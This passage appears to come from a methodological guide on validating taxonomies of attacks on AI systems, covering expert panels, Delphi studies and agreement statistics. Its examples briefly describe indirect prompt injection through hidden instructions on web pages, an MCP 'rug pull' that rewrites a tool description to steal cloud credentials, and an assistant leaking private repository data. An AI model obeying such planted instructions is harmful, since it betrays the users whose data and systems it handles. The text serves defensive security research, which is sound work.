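|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94% | More than 99% | More than 99% |
| 10% | 57% | 83% | 99% |
| 2% | 15% | 29% | 64% |

A panel of eight reviewers will find the obvious gaps, which is enough if the goal is only to catch embarrassing omissions. Even a panel of 50 has a good chance of missing a gap that one expert in fifty would notice.

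These figures are optimistic because reviewers with the same training tend to miss the same things. Imagine that half of all experts learned their trade in a tradition that covers the missing attack, and would notice the gap with probability 0.2. The other half learned theirs in a tradition that ignores it, and would never notice. An expert picked at random still has a 10% chance of noticing. But if the makers recruit 17 people who all share one tradition, and it is equally likely to be either, the panel's chance is:

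0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁷) + 0.5 × 0 ≈ 0.49

That is well below the 83% in the table, and recruiting more people from the same tradition cannot raise it above 50%. With eight reviewers from the tradition that covers the attack and nine from the other, the chance returns to 83%. Makers who have 17 people from one background and can add one more should therefore recruit that person from another background. The same problem applies to simulated panels, in which copies of one language model play the experts, because the copies share all their training.

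### Seventeen experts and an attack tree

Perhaps the best-documented expert review of an attack taxonomy concerns open-source software supply chains, not machine learning. Programmers routinely build on free components that strangers maintain, and an attacker who inserts malicious code into one can reach everyone who uses it. *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022) draws on 183 scientific works, along with blogs and incident reports, to list 107 distinct ways of inserting such code, called attack vectors, and links them to 94 real attacks or vulnerabilities.

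The vectors form an attack tree, with the attacker's goal at the top. Each branch below a goal is one way to achieve it. Creating a package whose name resembles a popular one, such as "dajngo" for "django", is near the top, and the ways to devise the name branch off below it. Insiders, such as a project's maintainers, were out of scope.

Before the review began, Ladisa and colleagues interviewed two specialists in user research and then piloted the expert survey with 37 academic researchers. They shortened the text and improved some questions as a result. To recruit the panel, they started with their own contacts and people whose work they had reviewed, then used snowball sampling to reach others. Seventeen experts responded between July and November 2021.

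The experts began with a tree test, in which reviewers place given attacks in the classes of a taxonomy before they see all of it. They made 311 placements, about 18 each, and 234 (75%) matched the tree. Ladisa and colleagues interpret this as overall agreement on the structure. It is decent evidence for the top-level classes, but the test didn't cover the branches below them. The 311 placements are also less informative than 311 separate opinions, because one expert who misread a class name could have got several wrong.

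Next, the experts explored the whole tree and rated it from 1 to 5. The table shows how many experts agreed, which for structure and usefulness means a rating of 4 or 5. The last two columns are calculated from those counts.

| What the experts judged | Agreed | 95% Wilson interval | Lawshe's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall structure | 14 of 17 (82%) | 59% to 94% | 0.65 |
| Completeness | 12 of 17 (71%) | 47% to 87% | 0.41 |
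| Use for understanding the attack surface | 15 of 17 (88%) | 66% to 97% | 0.76 |
| Use for understanding attackers' tactics and techniques | 12 of 17 (71%) | 47% to 87% | 0.41 |
| Use for understanding attackers' costs and benefits | 5 of 17 (29%) | 13% to 53% | −0.41 |

The attack surface is the set of places where an attacker could try to get in.

**The Wilson interval.** Another 17 experts would probably have given a somewhat different count. The Wilson interval is a range of plausible values for the share that would agree among all experts of this kind. Write p̂ for the observed share, n for the number of experts and z for a constant, which is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

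(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Twelve of the 17 experts declined to call the tree complete, which gives an interval of 47% to 87%. The true share among such experts could therefore be half or slightly more. The calculation assumes a random sample, which the 17 were not, so the true uncertainty is larger.

**Lawshe's content validity ratio.** The psychologist Charles Lawshe proposed this measure in 1975 for choosing the questions in employment tests. If nₑ of N experts approve an item, the ratio is:

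(nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

The ratio is 1 if everyone approves, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if nobody does. For completeness, which 12 of the 17 reviewers approved, it is (12 − 8.5)/8.5 ≈ 0.41. If all 17 had decided by tossing a coin, 12 or more would have approved about 7% of the time and 13 or more about 2% of the time, so the completeness result just misses the usual 5% threshold.

Lawshe's experts judged test items one by one. Reviewers of a catalogue could judge each of the 107 vectors in the same way, and Lawshe's ratio would then identify entries that few of them consider essential. It can't identify missing entries, because reviewers rate only the entries listed.

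Neither statistic measures how complete the tree is. If 71% of experts consider it complete, it may still cover 40% of attacks or 99%. Many of the experts had written the works from which Ladisa and colleagues built the tree, or at least came from the same circle. They were better placed to notice that the tree lacked attacks they had described than to think of attacks that nobody in the field had published.

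The usefulness ratings are more convincing because they vary. Experts who were just being polite would have approved of everything, but only five thought the tree helped explain attackers' costs and benefits. They also clearly disagreed with the name of one top-level class, "Develop and Advertise Distinct Malicious Package from Scratch", and such specific criticism is probably more useful to the makers than any of the percentages.

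Ladisa and colleagues changed names and moved branches in response, then published the revised tree. They were right to do so, but the percentages therefore describe the earlier version. They would have needed a second panel to find out whether the changes helped.

Only 12 of the 17 experts on the panel considered themselves knowledgeable about supply-chain security. None had a background in .NET or Objective-C, two of the 11 popular programming technologies on the survey's list, so the panel may have missed attacks specific to them.

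In a separate survey of 134 software developers, 53 chose to rate the tree, and 41 of them found it understandable. Developers also estimated the cost of various defences, and they mostly agreed with the experts. But for two defences, security testing of applications and vetting outside components before use, the experts' median cost rating was 5 and the developers' was 3. It isn't obvious which group was right, but asking only one of them would have missed the disagreement.

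### How a Delphi study works

Saeri and colleagues used a Delphi study to prioritize AI risks in general, from discrimination to cyberattacks. The experts rated 24 risk categories from an existing taxonomy, so the study did not test whether those were the right categories. The procedure would suit an attack catalogue equally well, though.

Saeri and colleagues began with six pilot sessions in which experts thought aloud as they completed the survey. The pilots showed that the harm scale's threshold for a catastrophic financial loss, $10 billion, was too low, because some risks already cost more than that each year. The team raised it to $100 billion. A loss of $50 billion then fit no level on the scale, but the team preferred this gap to adding another level to an already long survey.

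The first round took place in September 2025. Experts rated how severe each risk was, how vulnerable various groups and industries were to it, and who was responsible for dealing with it. They rated only risks within their expertise, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163. In October they saw charts of everyone's answers, along with anonymous comments and summaries of them, and could change their ratings. They did this again in November. The survey software filled in each person's earlier answers to save time. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

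The comments revealed faults that the ratings alone would not have shown. One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems themselves, but the scale for harm covered only people, property, institutions and the environment. Experts wrote that they didn't know how to apply it, and Saeri and colleagues left that risk out of their main charts. Another expert asked for an additional group for people such as those who don't get a loan because of a biased system, but the list already had a group that covered them, "affected stakeholder". At least one expert had not understood that label, so the remedy is to rename the group rather than add another.

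Saeri and colleagues counted ratings of vulnerability and responsibility as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and a majority matched it exactly. The required majority is 60% in the main text but 50% in the supplement. By this rule, the experts reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

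Some of that contrast may come from the consensus rule. "Extremely vulnerable" is the top of a five-point scale, so if it is the median, more than half of the experts must have chosen it, and the item automatically meets the 50% condition. An item in the middle of the scale can have a median of 3 even if only a few experts chose 3. The other condition is harder to meet at the top, where only ratings of 4 and 5 are within one point of the median, so the two effects partly offset each other. Makers who adopt a consensus rule should work out beforehand how it works at each point of the scale.

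The experts agreed much less about priorities. When Saeri and colleagues asked each expert to name up to three risks that concerned them most, only 27% chose the most popular answer, weapons and cyberattacks.

### Is agreement a sign of truth?

These figures describe agreement after the final round, but an item that ends with a consensus may have had one from the start. To measure convergence, which is a change between rounds, researchers have to compare the same people's answers in the first and last rounds, because experts drop out. If those who disagree with the majority are more likely to leave, the group will seem to converge without anyone changing their mind.

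Experts who change their answers may have learned something, such as that they had misread a definition or forgotten about an attack. Anonymity also means that nobody has to openly contradict a famous professor. But an expert who chose 2 and sees on a chart that nearly everyone else chose 4 may move to 3 only to avoid being the odd one out. If the form is already filled in with their earlier answers, experts may instead be tempted to leave them unchanged.

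Some of the experts in the 272-person study resisted the group. One dismissed other people's comments about the causes of bias as "a mere hand-waving argument", and another complained that colleagues underestimated the role of users in producing toxic content. We can't tell from these comments how many others quietly went along. Makers of a catalogue could find out more by asking everyone who changes a rating to give a reason. They could also have some of the panel answer a second time without seeing the group's answers. If those experts change their ratings just as much as the rest, the feedback wasn't the cause.

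Even when reviewers sincerely agree, they can be wrong. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting did. If all the members of a panel err in the same direction, showing them each other's answers will not correct the error.

How much agreement among reviewers matters depends on the question. Whether to call an attack data poisoning or prompt injection is partly a matter of convention, and agreement is most of what the makers need to settle a convention. Whether an attack is relevant to customer-service chatbots is a factual matter, and agreement among informed people is some evidence about it. Agreement is very weak evidence that a catalogue is complete. If 16 experts rate a catalogue complete and a seventeenth describes a working attack that has no place in it, the seventeenth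 is right, even though the ratings would show that person as an outlier. Makers should therefore investigate every reported gap rather than put it to a vote.

### List, classify, rate

The order of the tasks matters because what people see first tends to bias their later judgements towards it, an effect called anchoring. Reviewers who have just studied a list of six classes will find it harder to think of a seventh. The survey behind *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), a taxonomy of faults in AI agents, risked this problem by asking an open question about what was missing only after participants had looked through the full taxonomy and rated the relevance of 34 types of fault. The whole survey was expected to take 10 to 15 minutes, which allows less than half a minute per rating even if participants did nothing else.

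A better order is to have reviewers list attacks unaided, then classify examples, and rate the catalogue last. Ladisa and colleagues followed part of this order by running the tree test before they showed the tree. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, participants also classified before rating. Each sorted five scenarios with the new taxonomy and two rival ones, then scored all three for ease of use, so the scores reflected experience of using them. The scenarios included real incidents and came from a pool that the makers had not used to build their taxonomy.

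The chatbot team could apply the full order like this:

1. Give each reviewer a description of the chatbot, without the catalogue, and ask for every attack they can think of. They should work alone, so that one person's list doesn't steer another's.
2. Show them the names and definitions of the six classes and have them place the ten test attacks, with "none" and "more than one" as possible answers.
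3. Let them study the whole catalogue, rate its clarity, completeness and usefulness, and explain any low rating.
4. Ask again what is missing, since some people think of a gap only after they have seen what is there.

The lists from step 1 are a reference set that the makers did not write, and the overlap between lists can help estimate how many attacks nobody listed. If several reviewers list the malicious model file and then answer "none" when asked to classify it, the team has found a gap without asking anyone to rate completeness.

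This order has two drawbacks. Writing an unaided list takes perhaps half an hour of concentrated work, and busy experts who would tick boxes for ten minutes may refuse. Existing lists will also influence the reviewers' answers, because most people in the field have already read the OWASP Top 10 or looked through ATLAS. Incident responders may be the most useful people for the first step, since they can write down what they have seen happen instead of what they remember from a list.

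## Overlapping categories and agreement between reviewers

Reviewers who classify the same attacks will disagree about some of them. Sometimes one reviewer has misread a definition or overlooked a detail, and a second look will resolve the disagreement. In other cases the attack fits two classes equally well, and careful reviewers will still choose differently. People building a taxonomy need to tell these cases apart, because finding better reviewers won't resolve disagreements caused by overlapping classes.

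### Where overlap comes from

Overlap usually arises because classes describe different aspects of an attack. In the chatbot catalogue, data poisoning refers to what the attacker tampers with, prompt injection to the method, model extraction to the goal and resource exhaustion to the damage. Every attack has a target, a method, a goal and an effect, so it can easily belong to two of these classes.

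Attack 8, the web page with hidden instructions, is poisoning if classified by its target and injection if classified by its method. Two reviewers may therefore label it differently even if they agree on every fact about the attack. Longer definitions won't help them unless the definitions also state whether target or method takes priority.

Classes can also refer to different stages of an attack. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a system and later triggers with a particular input. For *Agents of Chaos*, two coders independently classified published attacks on AI agents, including a backdoor that took effect while the agent was using a tool. One coder filed it under attacks on tools because the harm appeared there, and the other filed it under backdoors because the attacker had planted it beforehand.

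Attacks with several steps can fit a different class at each step. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists 38 threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to outside tools and data. In one incident it describes, from early 2025, attackers put malicious files into public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A developer's AI assistant read one of the files, followed its instructions and used a second tool to leak data from private repositories. The paper cites this incident as evidence for three of its threats: indirect prompt injection, data theft through a tool's output, and the chaining of tools that are harmless on their own.

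Some overlap arises when a taxonomy lists a broad class beside a narrower one. For *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), two experts checked the labels that software had given to 115 attacks on language models. At the finest level, they disagreed about 34. In 29 of those cases, one expert accepted the software's label and the other proposed a more specific one in the same branch. Comparing only the combination of target and technique removed 18 of the 34 disagreements and raised agreement from 70% to 86%. The other 16 involved attacks that straddled a boundary between categories.

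### A tool that changes after approval

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to a language model. Each tool has a plain-language description, which the model uses to decide which tool to call. In a "rug pull", one of the threats in MCP-38, someone changes a tool after the user has approved it. In one scenario, a developer installs a calculator that passes review. Six months later, an attacker takes over the maintainer's account and edits the calculator's description to include instructions for stealing cloud credentials, a change the developer never sees.

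Shen and colleagues compared their threats with the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a sister list to the one for language models. They write that the rug pull fits several of its classes but matches none precisely. They don't say which classes, but some are obvious candidates. The tool comes from an outside supplier, so the attack fits supply chain vulnerabilities. The new description gives the agent a different aim, which fits agent goal hijack. The agent then uses its tools against the user, which fits tool misuse.

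Yet in their comparison table, Shen and colleagues put the rug pull in only one agentic class, supply chain vulnerabilities. Just below the table, they list it among the threats with no OWASP equivalent. Three specialists working together gave three different answers in one paper about where the threat belongs, so we can hardly expect outside reviewers to agree.

MCP-38 also has overlaps. Attack 8 fits both "resource content poisoning", where a page or file that a tool returns contains instructions, and "indirect prompt injection", where instructions sit in outside data that a tool brings in. Shen and colleagues' rule was to merge threats with the same root cause and attack surface. These two look like good candidates, but they are in different risk categories with different general remedies. The category remedy for resource content poisoning is to check tool descriptions, which would not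 protect against a malicious web page. The advice in the threat's own entry, to clean the retrieved content, is better.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement makes a catalogue look better than it is, because even reviewers who guess will sometimes match. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960. Suppose two reviewers independently label 100 attacks:

| | B: poisoning | B: injection | Total |
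|---|---|---|---|
| A: poisoning | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A: injection | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 35 = 75 attacks, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.75. For the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, imagine that each reviewer used the same mix of labels but handed them out at random. Both would choose poisoning for 0.50 × 0.55 of the attacks and injection for 0.50 × 0.45:

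pₑ = 0.275 + 0.225 = 0.50

The most by which anyone could beat chance is 1 − pₑ. These reviewers beat it by pₒ − pₑ. Cohen's kappa is the second quantity as a share of the first:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5

The reviewers' agreement was halfway between chance and perfect agreement. With more classes, pₑ has one product for each class, and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

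There is no agreed minimum for kappa. *Demo* (2025), a study of errors by language models, uses 0.60 as the usual minimum for strong agreement but notes that many texts set it at 0.80. Our two reviewers' kappa is below both thresholds, although the estimate is uncertain because the sample was 100. A simple approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.33 to 0.67.

Small samples make estimates of agreement much less precise. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a panel of four language models rated the severity of 18 software defects that the author had already rated. Kappa was 0.458, with an interval from 0.008 to 0.811. That interval runs from near chance to what most researchers would call strong agreement.

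### When nearly every attack is in one class

Kappa can be close to zero even if reviewers almost always agree. Suppose that both reviewers label 94 of 100 attacks as injection. Reviewer A labels three others as poisoning that B calls injection, and B labels another three as poisoning that A calls injection. Each has used "injection" 97 times and "poisoning" three times:

pₑ = 0.97² + 0.03² = 0.9418

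κ = (0.94 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418) ≈ −0.03

If the same six disagreements had occurred in a balanced sample, with 47 joint labels in each class, kappa would have been 0.88. Statisticians call this dependence on class balance the prevalence problem.

The low figure is a fair warning, because each reviewer labelled three attacks as poisoning but they chose different ones. This gives no evidence that either reviewer can recognise poisoning. A simple remedy is to report agreement for each class, by dividing the labels on which the reviewers matched by all the labels they gave in that class. Agreement is then 188/194, or 97%, for injection and 0/6 for poisoning. Makers who care about a rare class should also put more examples of it in the test, and say that they did.

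In *Agents of Chaos*, coders recorded whether each of 98 papers had an empirical component. They agreed on 97 papers (98.98%), but kappa was about 0. If one coder gave all 98 papers the same label, the agreement expected by chance is also 97/98, and kappa is exactly 0.

### Other statistics for other tasks

Cohen's kappa is for two reviewers who each give every attack one label from an unordered set. Other tasks require other measures:

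| Task | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Two reviewers choose from ordered levels, such as severity | Weighted kappa |
| More than two reviewers take part, or some labels are missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Reviewers may give an attack several labels | Jaccard index, or a version of alpha for sets |

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike. That suits attack classes, since poisoning is no nearer to injection than to extraction. For severity it is too harsh, because "low" against "medium" is a smaller disagreement than "low" against "high". Weighted kappa gives each pair of levels i and j a penalty wᵢⱼ, which is 0 when they match:

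κ_w = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼoᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼeᵢⱼ

Here oᵢⱼ is the share of attacks that reviewer A puts at level i and reviewer B at level j, and eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. Suppose the severity ratings of 100 attacks look like this:

| | B: low | B: medium | B: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: low | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| A: medium | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| A: high | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Ordinary kappa is 0.39. If the penalty is the number of levels between the two ratings, the average penalty is 0.40, compared with 0.84 by chance, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.40/0.84 ≈ 0.52. If the penalty is the square of that distance, weighted kappa rises to 0.67. Researchers who report weighted kappa therefore need to state their weights.

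Studies also need to state when they measured agreement between reviewers. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns attacks on websites, weighted kappa between pairs of experts rose from 0.22–0.41 to 0.93–0.97 after they calibrated their scoring. According to a note to the results, agreement after reviewers have settled their disputes does not replace an independent check. A fourth expert did check the scores, and the result, 0.85 on a related measure, is more informative than the 0.97.

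Klaus Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works with any number of reviewers and tolerates gaps, as in this example:

| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack W | Poisoning | Poisoning | Poisoning |
| Attack X | Poisoning | Injection | – |
| Attack Y | Injection | Injection | Injection |
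| Attack Z | Injection | – | – |

Attack Z drops out because there is nothing to compare its one label with. Of the remaining eight labels, the two on attack X disagree, so Dₒ = 2/8 = 0.25. Four of the eight are poisoning and four are injection. Two labels drawn at random from the eight would differ 4/7 of the time, so Dₑ ≈ 0.57 and α ≈ 0.56. For the earlier example of 100 attacks and two reviewers, alpha is 0.50, the same as kappa. Makers need alpha mainly for panels whose members label only the attacks they know about, as in the surveys by O'Brien and Saeri.

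The Jaccard index compares two sets of labels by dividing the number of labels they share by the number of distinct labels in the two sets combined. If one reviewer labels attack 8 as both poisoning and injection, and another labels it as injection only, the index is 1/2.

### Two studies with good agreement

In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026) used the Jaccard index to test a taxonomy for reporting AI security incidents. They first held 30- to 60-minute calls with twelve experts from red teaming, the security industry, AI governance and market oversight to ask what a reporting scheme should contain. Half of the experts wanted it to record the attacker's intent, while only one asked for the hardware. Two of the researchers tried the scheme on 16 incidents and reworded parts of it. Three researchers then used the new version to label five incidents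 from existing databases.

The agreement index ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 among the three human coders, with a mean of 0.71. ChatGPT's agreement with them was about 0.55, and Bieringer and colleagues concluded that language models should only assist people with this task.

These figures can't be compared with kappa, because the Jaccard index doesn't correct for chance agreement. If two people each pick two labels at random from a list of three, their average index is 0.56. Chance agreement was probably much lower here, since the scheme has many fields with open answers, but the paper gives no estimate of it. All three coders were also authors, so the test can't show how other people would use the scheme. It did show that the coders disagreed most about harm, a subject that two of them knew far less about than the third. This suggests that coders need guidance or training, and that the classes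 themselves may not be at fault.

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) sorts failures of AI systems in everyday use into six classes, such as infrastructure, integration, and safety and compliance. Most of these failures involve no attacker. A senior engineer at Meta received the class definitions and descriptions of 20 incidents, without Bajaj's labels, and chose the same class as Bajaj for all 20 (kappa = 1.00, chance agreement = 0.21).

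This is encouraging, but 20 matches don't establish that people will always agree. The 95% Wilson interval for agreement goes down to 84%, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.80. Bajaj used only one outside annotator, and she discloses that she cites a paper the annotator wrote. The sample covered five of the six classes because Bajaj had no real incidents for the sixth.

The engineer flagged four of the incidents as ambiguous and still matched Bajaj on each. Two involved false legal advice or invented citations from a language model. They could have been classified by the model's behaviour, but both annotators classified them by their legal consequences. For a driving error by a Waymo car, both used the named cause instead. Perhaps the definitions made these choices clear, or perhaps the wording of the descriptions suggested the labels. A simple program that searched the descriptions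 for keywords matched 49 of Bajaj's 50 labels, although she had developed its keywords on the same incidents. A stricter test would use descriptions written by someone who doesn't know the taxonomy.

### What counts as one attack

The annotators in these two studies received a fixed list of incidents. Reviewers who read papers or incident reports have to decide where one attack ends and the next begins, and kappa doesn't measure their agreement on that.

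Two coders for *Agents of Chaos* recorded 280 and 251 attacks from the same literature. Their lists contained 367 different attacks, of which only 164 appeared on both. Both coders had assigned a main class to 159 of these shared attacks, and they chose the same class for 125, or 79%. That gives a kappa of 0.75, which is good for eight classes. But those 125 attacks are only 34% of the 367 that at least one coder recorded.

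The 34% makes the classes look less reliable than they are. If one coder treats a method as a single attack and the other splits it in two, their records may not match even though both read the source correctly. The paper states that its kappa excludes this kind of disagreement. Readers who see only the kappa of 0.75 could conclude that two people would produce much the same catalogue, but the two coders did not. A resolver then compared all the records with the sources to produce the final list of 284 attacks.

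Matching is also likely to favour easy cases. Two coders are more likely to record a well-known attack in the same way than an obscure one with several steps, so the attacks most likely to cause disagreement may never enter the calculation. Makers can reduce this problem by having reviewers agree on a list of attacks before classifying them. They should then report the overlap between the original lists as well as kappa.

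Agreement was much lower for some of the other fields. The coders agreed on the part of a system that a safeguard protects (its target) in 41% of matched records, with a kappa of 0.37. They agreed on the type of safeguard in 69%, but kappa was only slightly higher, at 0.41. More than half of all safeguards in the final data are preventive, so coders would agree by chance far more often on type than on target, a difference that is visible only when both figures are reported.

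### Agreement on the wrong label

Reviewers can also agree on a wrong label. Suppose two reviewers see a log of attack 9, in which a competitor copies the chatbot's model by sending so many queries that the service goes down. The log shows the queries and the outage, but not the copy on the competitor's computer. Both reviewers label the attack resource exhaustion and miss the theft, yet their kappa over a hundred such logs could be 1.

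Kappa measures how consistently reviewers answer, so it can be high even when their answers are wrong. To test correctness, a taxonomy's makers need cases where they have better evidence of what happened than the reviewers do, such as exercises in which a red team recorded its own actions.

### Repairing an overlap

The simplest fix is to merge the classes that reviewers confuse. Biege, Brockhoff and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy for Cybersecurity Incident Response Influence Factors*, decided in advance to stop revising once kappa reached 0.61. Their first attempt scored 0.39, mainly because of vague class names and descriptions. Clearer wording and splitting statements that contained several factors raised kappa to 0.527. They then combined similar classes. People management (69% agreement), human resource management (33%) and daily work management (27%) became a single management class with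 77% agreement, and kappa for the whole taxonomy rose to 0.721.

Part of the improvement is automatic, because merging classes turns every disagreement between them into agreement and can't create new disagreements. Raw agreement therefore never falls. After merging, Biege and colleagues could no longer distinguish a hiring problem from a badly planned shift. Whether that matters depends on how people will use the taxonomy. Poisoning and injection call for different defences, so merging them would be a poor way to raise kappa.

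Splitting helps if makers give the overlap its own class. The chatbot team could create a class for instructions hidden in retrieved content and exclude such attacks from both poisoning and injection. Attack 8 would then belong to only one class. But six classes form 15 pairs, and adding a class for every pair would make the catalogue unusable.

A precedence rule keeps the classes and states which one takes priority when an attack fits more than one. *Agents of Chaos* bases the main class on the mechanism that makes an attack work, not on where its effects appear. The resolver therefore put the disputed backdoor under backdoors. Poisoning of memory or retrieved data is the main class only if the attack can't work without it. If the data only deliver an instruction, the attack is prompt injection, which would settle attack 8. Such a rule takes little effort, but reviewers can apply it only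 if they have the necessary information. For example, a rule that put goals before effects would classify attack 9 as model extraction, but a reviewer with only the log would still get it wrong.

Taxonomy makers can instead allow several labels for one item. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) does this in its taxonomy of how companies, courts and others respond to AI incidents. If a court orders a company to pay damages, the response counts as both a court action and a financial remedy. The paper gives boundary rules and worked examples, which is good practice, but one example contradicts a rule. The rule treats a regulator's fine as a regulatory action only, while the example labels a $10 million fine as a financial remedy too. A reviewer who follows the rule would disagree with one who follows the example, so makers should also test their examples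 on outsiders.

The most thorough repair is to replace the single list of classes with separate dimensions. Attacks 8 and 9 might then look like this:

| Dimension | Attack 8 | Attack 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Hidden instructions | Large numbers of queries |
| Way in | Retrieved web page | Public chat window |
| Goal | Unknown | Copy the model |
| Effect | Depends on the instructions | Copied model; outage |

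Nobody has to decide whether attack 8 counts as poisoning, and "unknown" is a valid entry. Bieringer and colleagues go further by recording weaknesses and incidents separately. An incident can then link to several weaknesses and vice versa, which is useful for attacks with several steps.

Adding dimensions to a taxonomy creates more work and more chances to disagree. Early feedback on one such scheme was that it was bureaucratic and asked for information that the person reporting an incident might not have. Each new dimension also needs its own test of agreement. In *Agents of Chaos*, the main class had the highest kappa of all the fields reported, so moving information into other fields may move the disagreement there rather than reduce it.

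### Do classes have to exclude one another?

Nickerson's definition of a taxonomy requires every object to have exactly one value on each dimension, and this rule has several benefits. If each attack has one class, the classes' shares add up to 100% and analysts can compare them across years. Bajaj designed her classes so that a company can send each failure to the team responsible for fixing it, which is harder if three teams receive the same report. Exclusive classes also push taxonomy makers to write clear definitions, because a vague boundary may go unnoticed for years if reviewers can always add a second label.

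Counts can confuse people when an entry can have several labels. Popchanovska and colleagues added nine subcategories to an existing taxonomy. These make up 37% to 42% of the labels in their three databases, but 77% to 81% of the classified entries have at least one of them. Both sets of figures are correct, and a careless reader could use either as the measure of how common the new responses are.

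The case against exclusive categories is that real attacks have several important features, and forcing reviewers to choose one category discards some of them. If attack 8 appears only under injection, the person who decides which websites the chatbot may retrieve might never read about it. A forced choice can also create disagreement, because two reviewers who would both have given attack 8 the same two labels may each drop a different one, which counts as a disagreement when kappa is calculated. Makers can also impose exclusivity by rule, as in *Agents of Chaos*, so a perfect laconicity score can reflect the rules more than the attacks.

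The case against exclusive classes is stronger for threat modelling, because missing an attack may leave a system undefended, while reading about it twice wastes only a few minutes. For statistics, exclusive classes are worth the trouble. A catalogue can serve both purposes if each attack has one main class for counting and as many other labels as it needs for searching. Attack 8, for example, would be counted as injection and also listed under poisoning. The catalogue's makers would then have to measure agreement twice, because reviewers may well agree that both labels fit but disagree about which should be the main class.

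## Estimating how many attacks a catalogue misses

In the supply-chain study, 12 of the 17 experts called the attack tree complete, but this meant only that they hadn't noticed anything missing. An expert who had never heard of a missing attack would give the same answer as one who had searched thoroughly and found no gaps.

Suppose a catalogue is either complete or has one gap that a tenth of experts would notice. A reviewer will certainly approve the complete catalogue, and will approve the one with the gap 90% of the time. If the makers thought the two cases equally likely before the review, one approval should lower their probability of a gap from 50% to 0.45/0.95 ≈ 47%. If the reviewer instead described a relevant attack that the catalogue doesn't cover, that probability would rise to 100%.

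Better methods therefore start from actual attacks and check whether the catalogue has a place for each one, or use reviewers' own lists to estimate how many attacks nobody has named:

| Method | Input | Output | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with another catalogue | A second list for the same kind of system | Entries that have no counterpart | Both lists have the same gap |
| Comparison with incidents and code | Records of attacks or software flaws | Recorded attacks that fit no class | Nobody recorded the attack |
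| Saturation | Lists from a series of reviewers | A point where new reviewers add nothing | The reviewers all know the same attacks |
| Capture-recapture | Independent lists from two or more reviewers | An estimate of how many attacks nobody listed | The lists aren't independent |

### Comparison with another catalogue

Makers who use a second catalogue as their reference set try to place each of its entries in their own catalogue. They record whether the match is full, partial or missing, then decide whether each missing entry is an oversight or out of scope.

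Comparing a taxonomy with outside frameworks can reveal missing categories only if the comparison starts from the outside frameworks, as Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) explain in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*. Eticas audits AI systems, and its taxonomy covers risks in general, from discrimination to energy use. They took each of its eight public categories and looked for matches in 18 outside frameworks. Three categories, including security and misuse, had close matches in ten or more. The resulting table has rows only for categories that Eticas already has, so it can't show whether one is missing.

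They also looked in the Eticas taxonomy for each of the twelve risk areas in NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI. The taxonomy covered seven directly and four partly, and had no counterpart for intellectual property. Coverage is therefore 7/12 (58%) if only direct matches count and 11/12 (92%) if partial ones do too, so a coverage figure means little without the counting rule.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues did not add a category for intellectual property because an existing subcategory already covered leaks of proprietary information, and they consider copyright and patents beyond what a system audit can measure. They would rather state the gap and send users to another framework than claim a weak match. Makers of attack catalogues should do the same, because a loose matching rule will hide the gaps the check is meant to find.

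If the chatbot team mapped its six classes to ATLAS, it would find at least one related technique for each and might conclude that its catalogue was complete. But if it started from ATLAS and looked for a class to match each technique, it would reach Unsafe ML Artifacts and discover that it had no class for a malicious model file.

Checking a catalogue against a second one can't reveal an attack that both lack, which is a real risk when the people who made them have read the same papers. The second catalogue should therefore come from people with a different background. It should also be detailed, because twelve broad areas would fit into almost any taxonomy.

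### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, used a much more detailed reference set of 193 threats to systems in which several AI agents share memory and pass tasks to each other. They scored 16 security frameworks against each threat on a three-point scale. The best framework, from OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, scored 65.3%, and five threats were not covered by any framework.

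The 65.3% that Nguyen and colleagues report for the OWASP framework may be its average score divided by the maximum score. On a scale from 1 to 3, that would mean an average of 1.96, and a framework that ignored every threat would still score 33%. Reading 65.3% as the share of threats covered would contradict their finding that no framework covers a majority of any category, because a framework that covers most threats overall must cover most of the threats in at least one category.

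The scores also depend heavily on how Nguyen and colleagues made the reference set. They wrote 86 chapters on how multi-agent systems work, then had a generative model propose threats to each component, which produced about 1,700 candidates. One professional with an NVIDIA certification in AI agents did the first expert review, looking for threats that were redundant, wrong or out of scope. At two minutes per threat, the review would take almost 57 hours.

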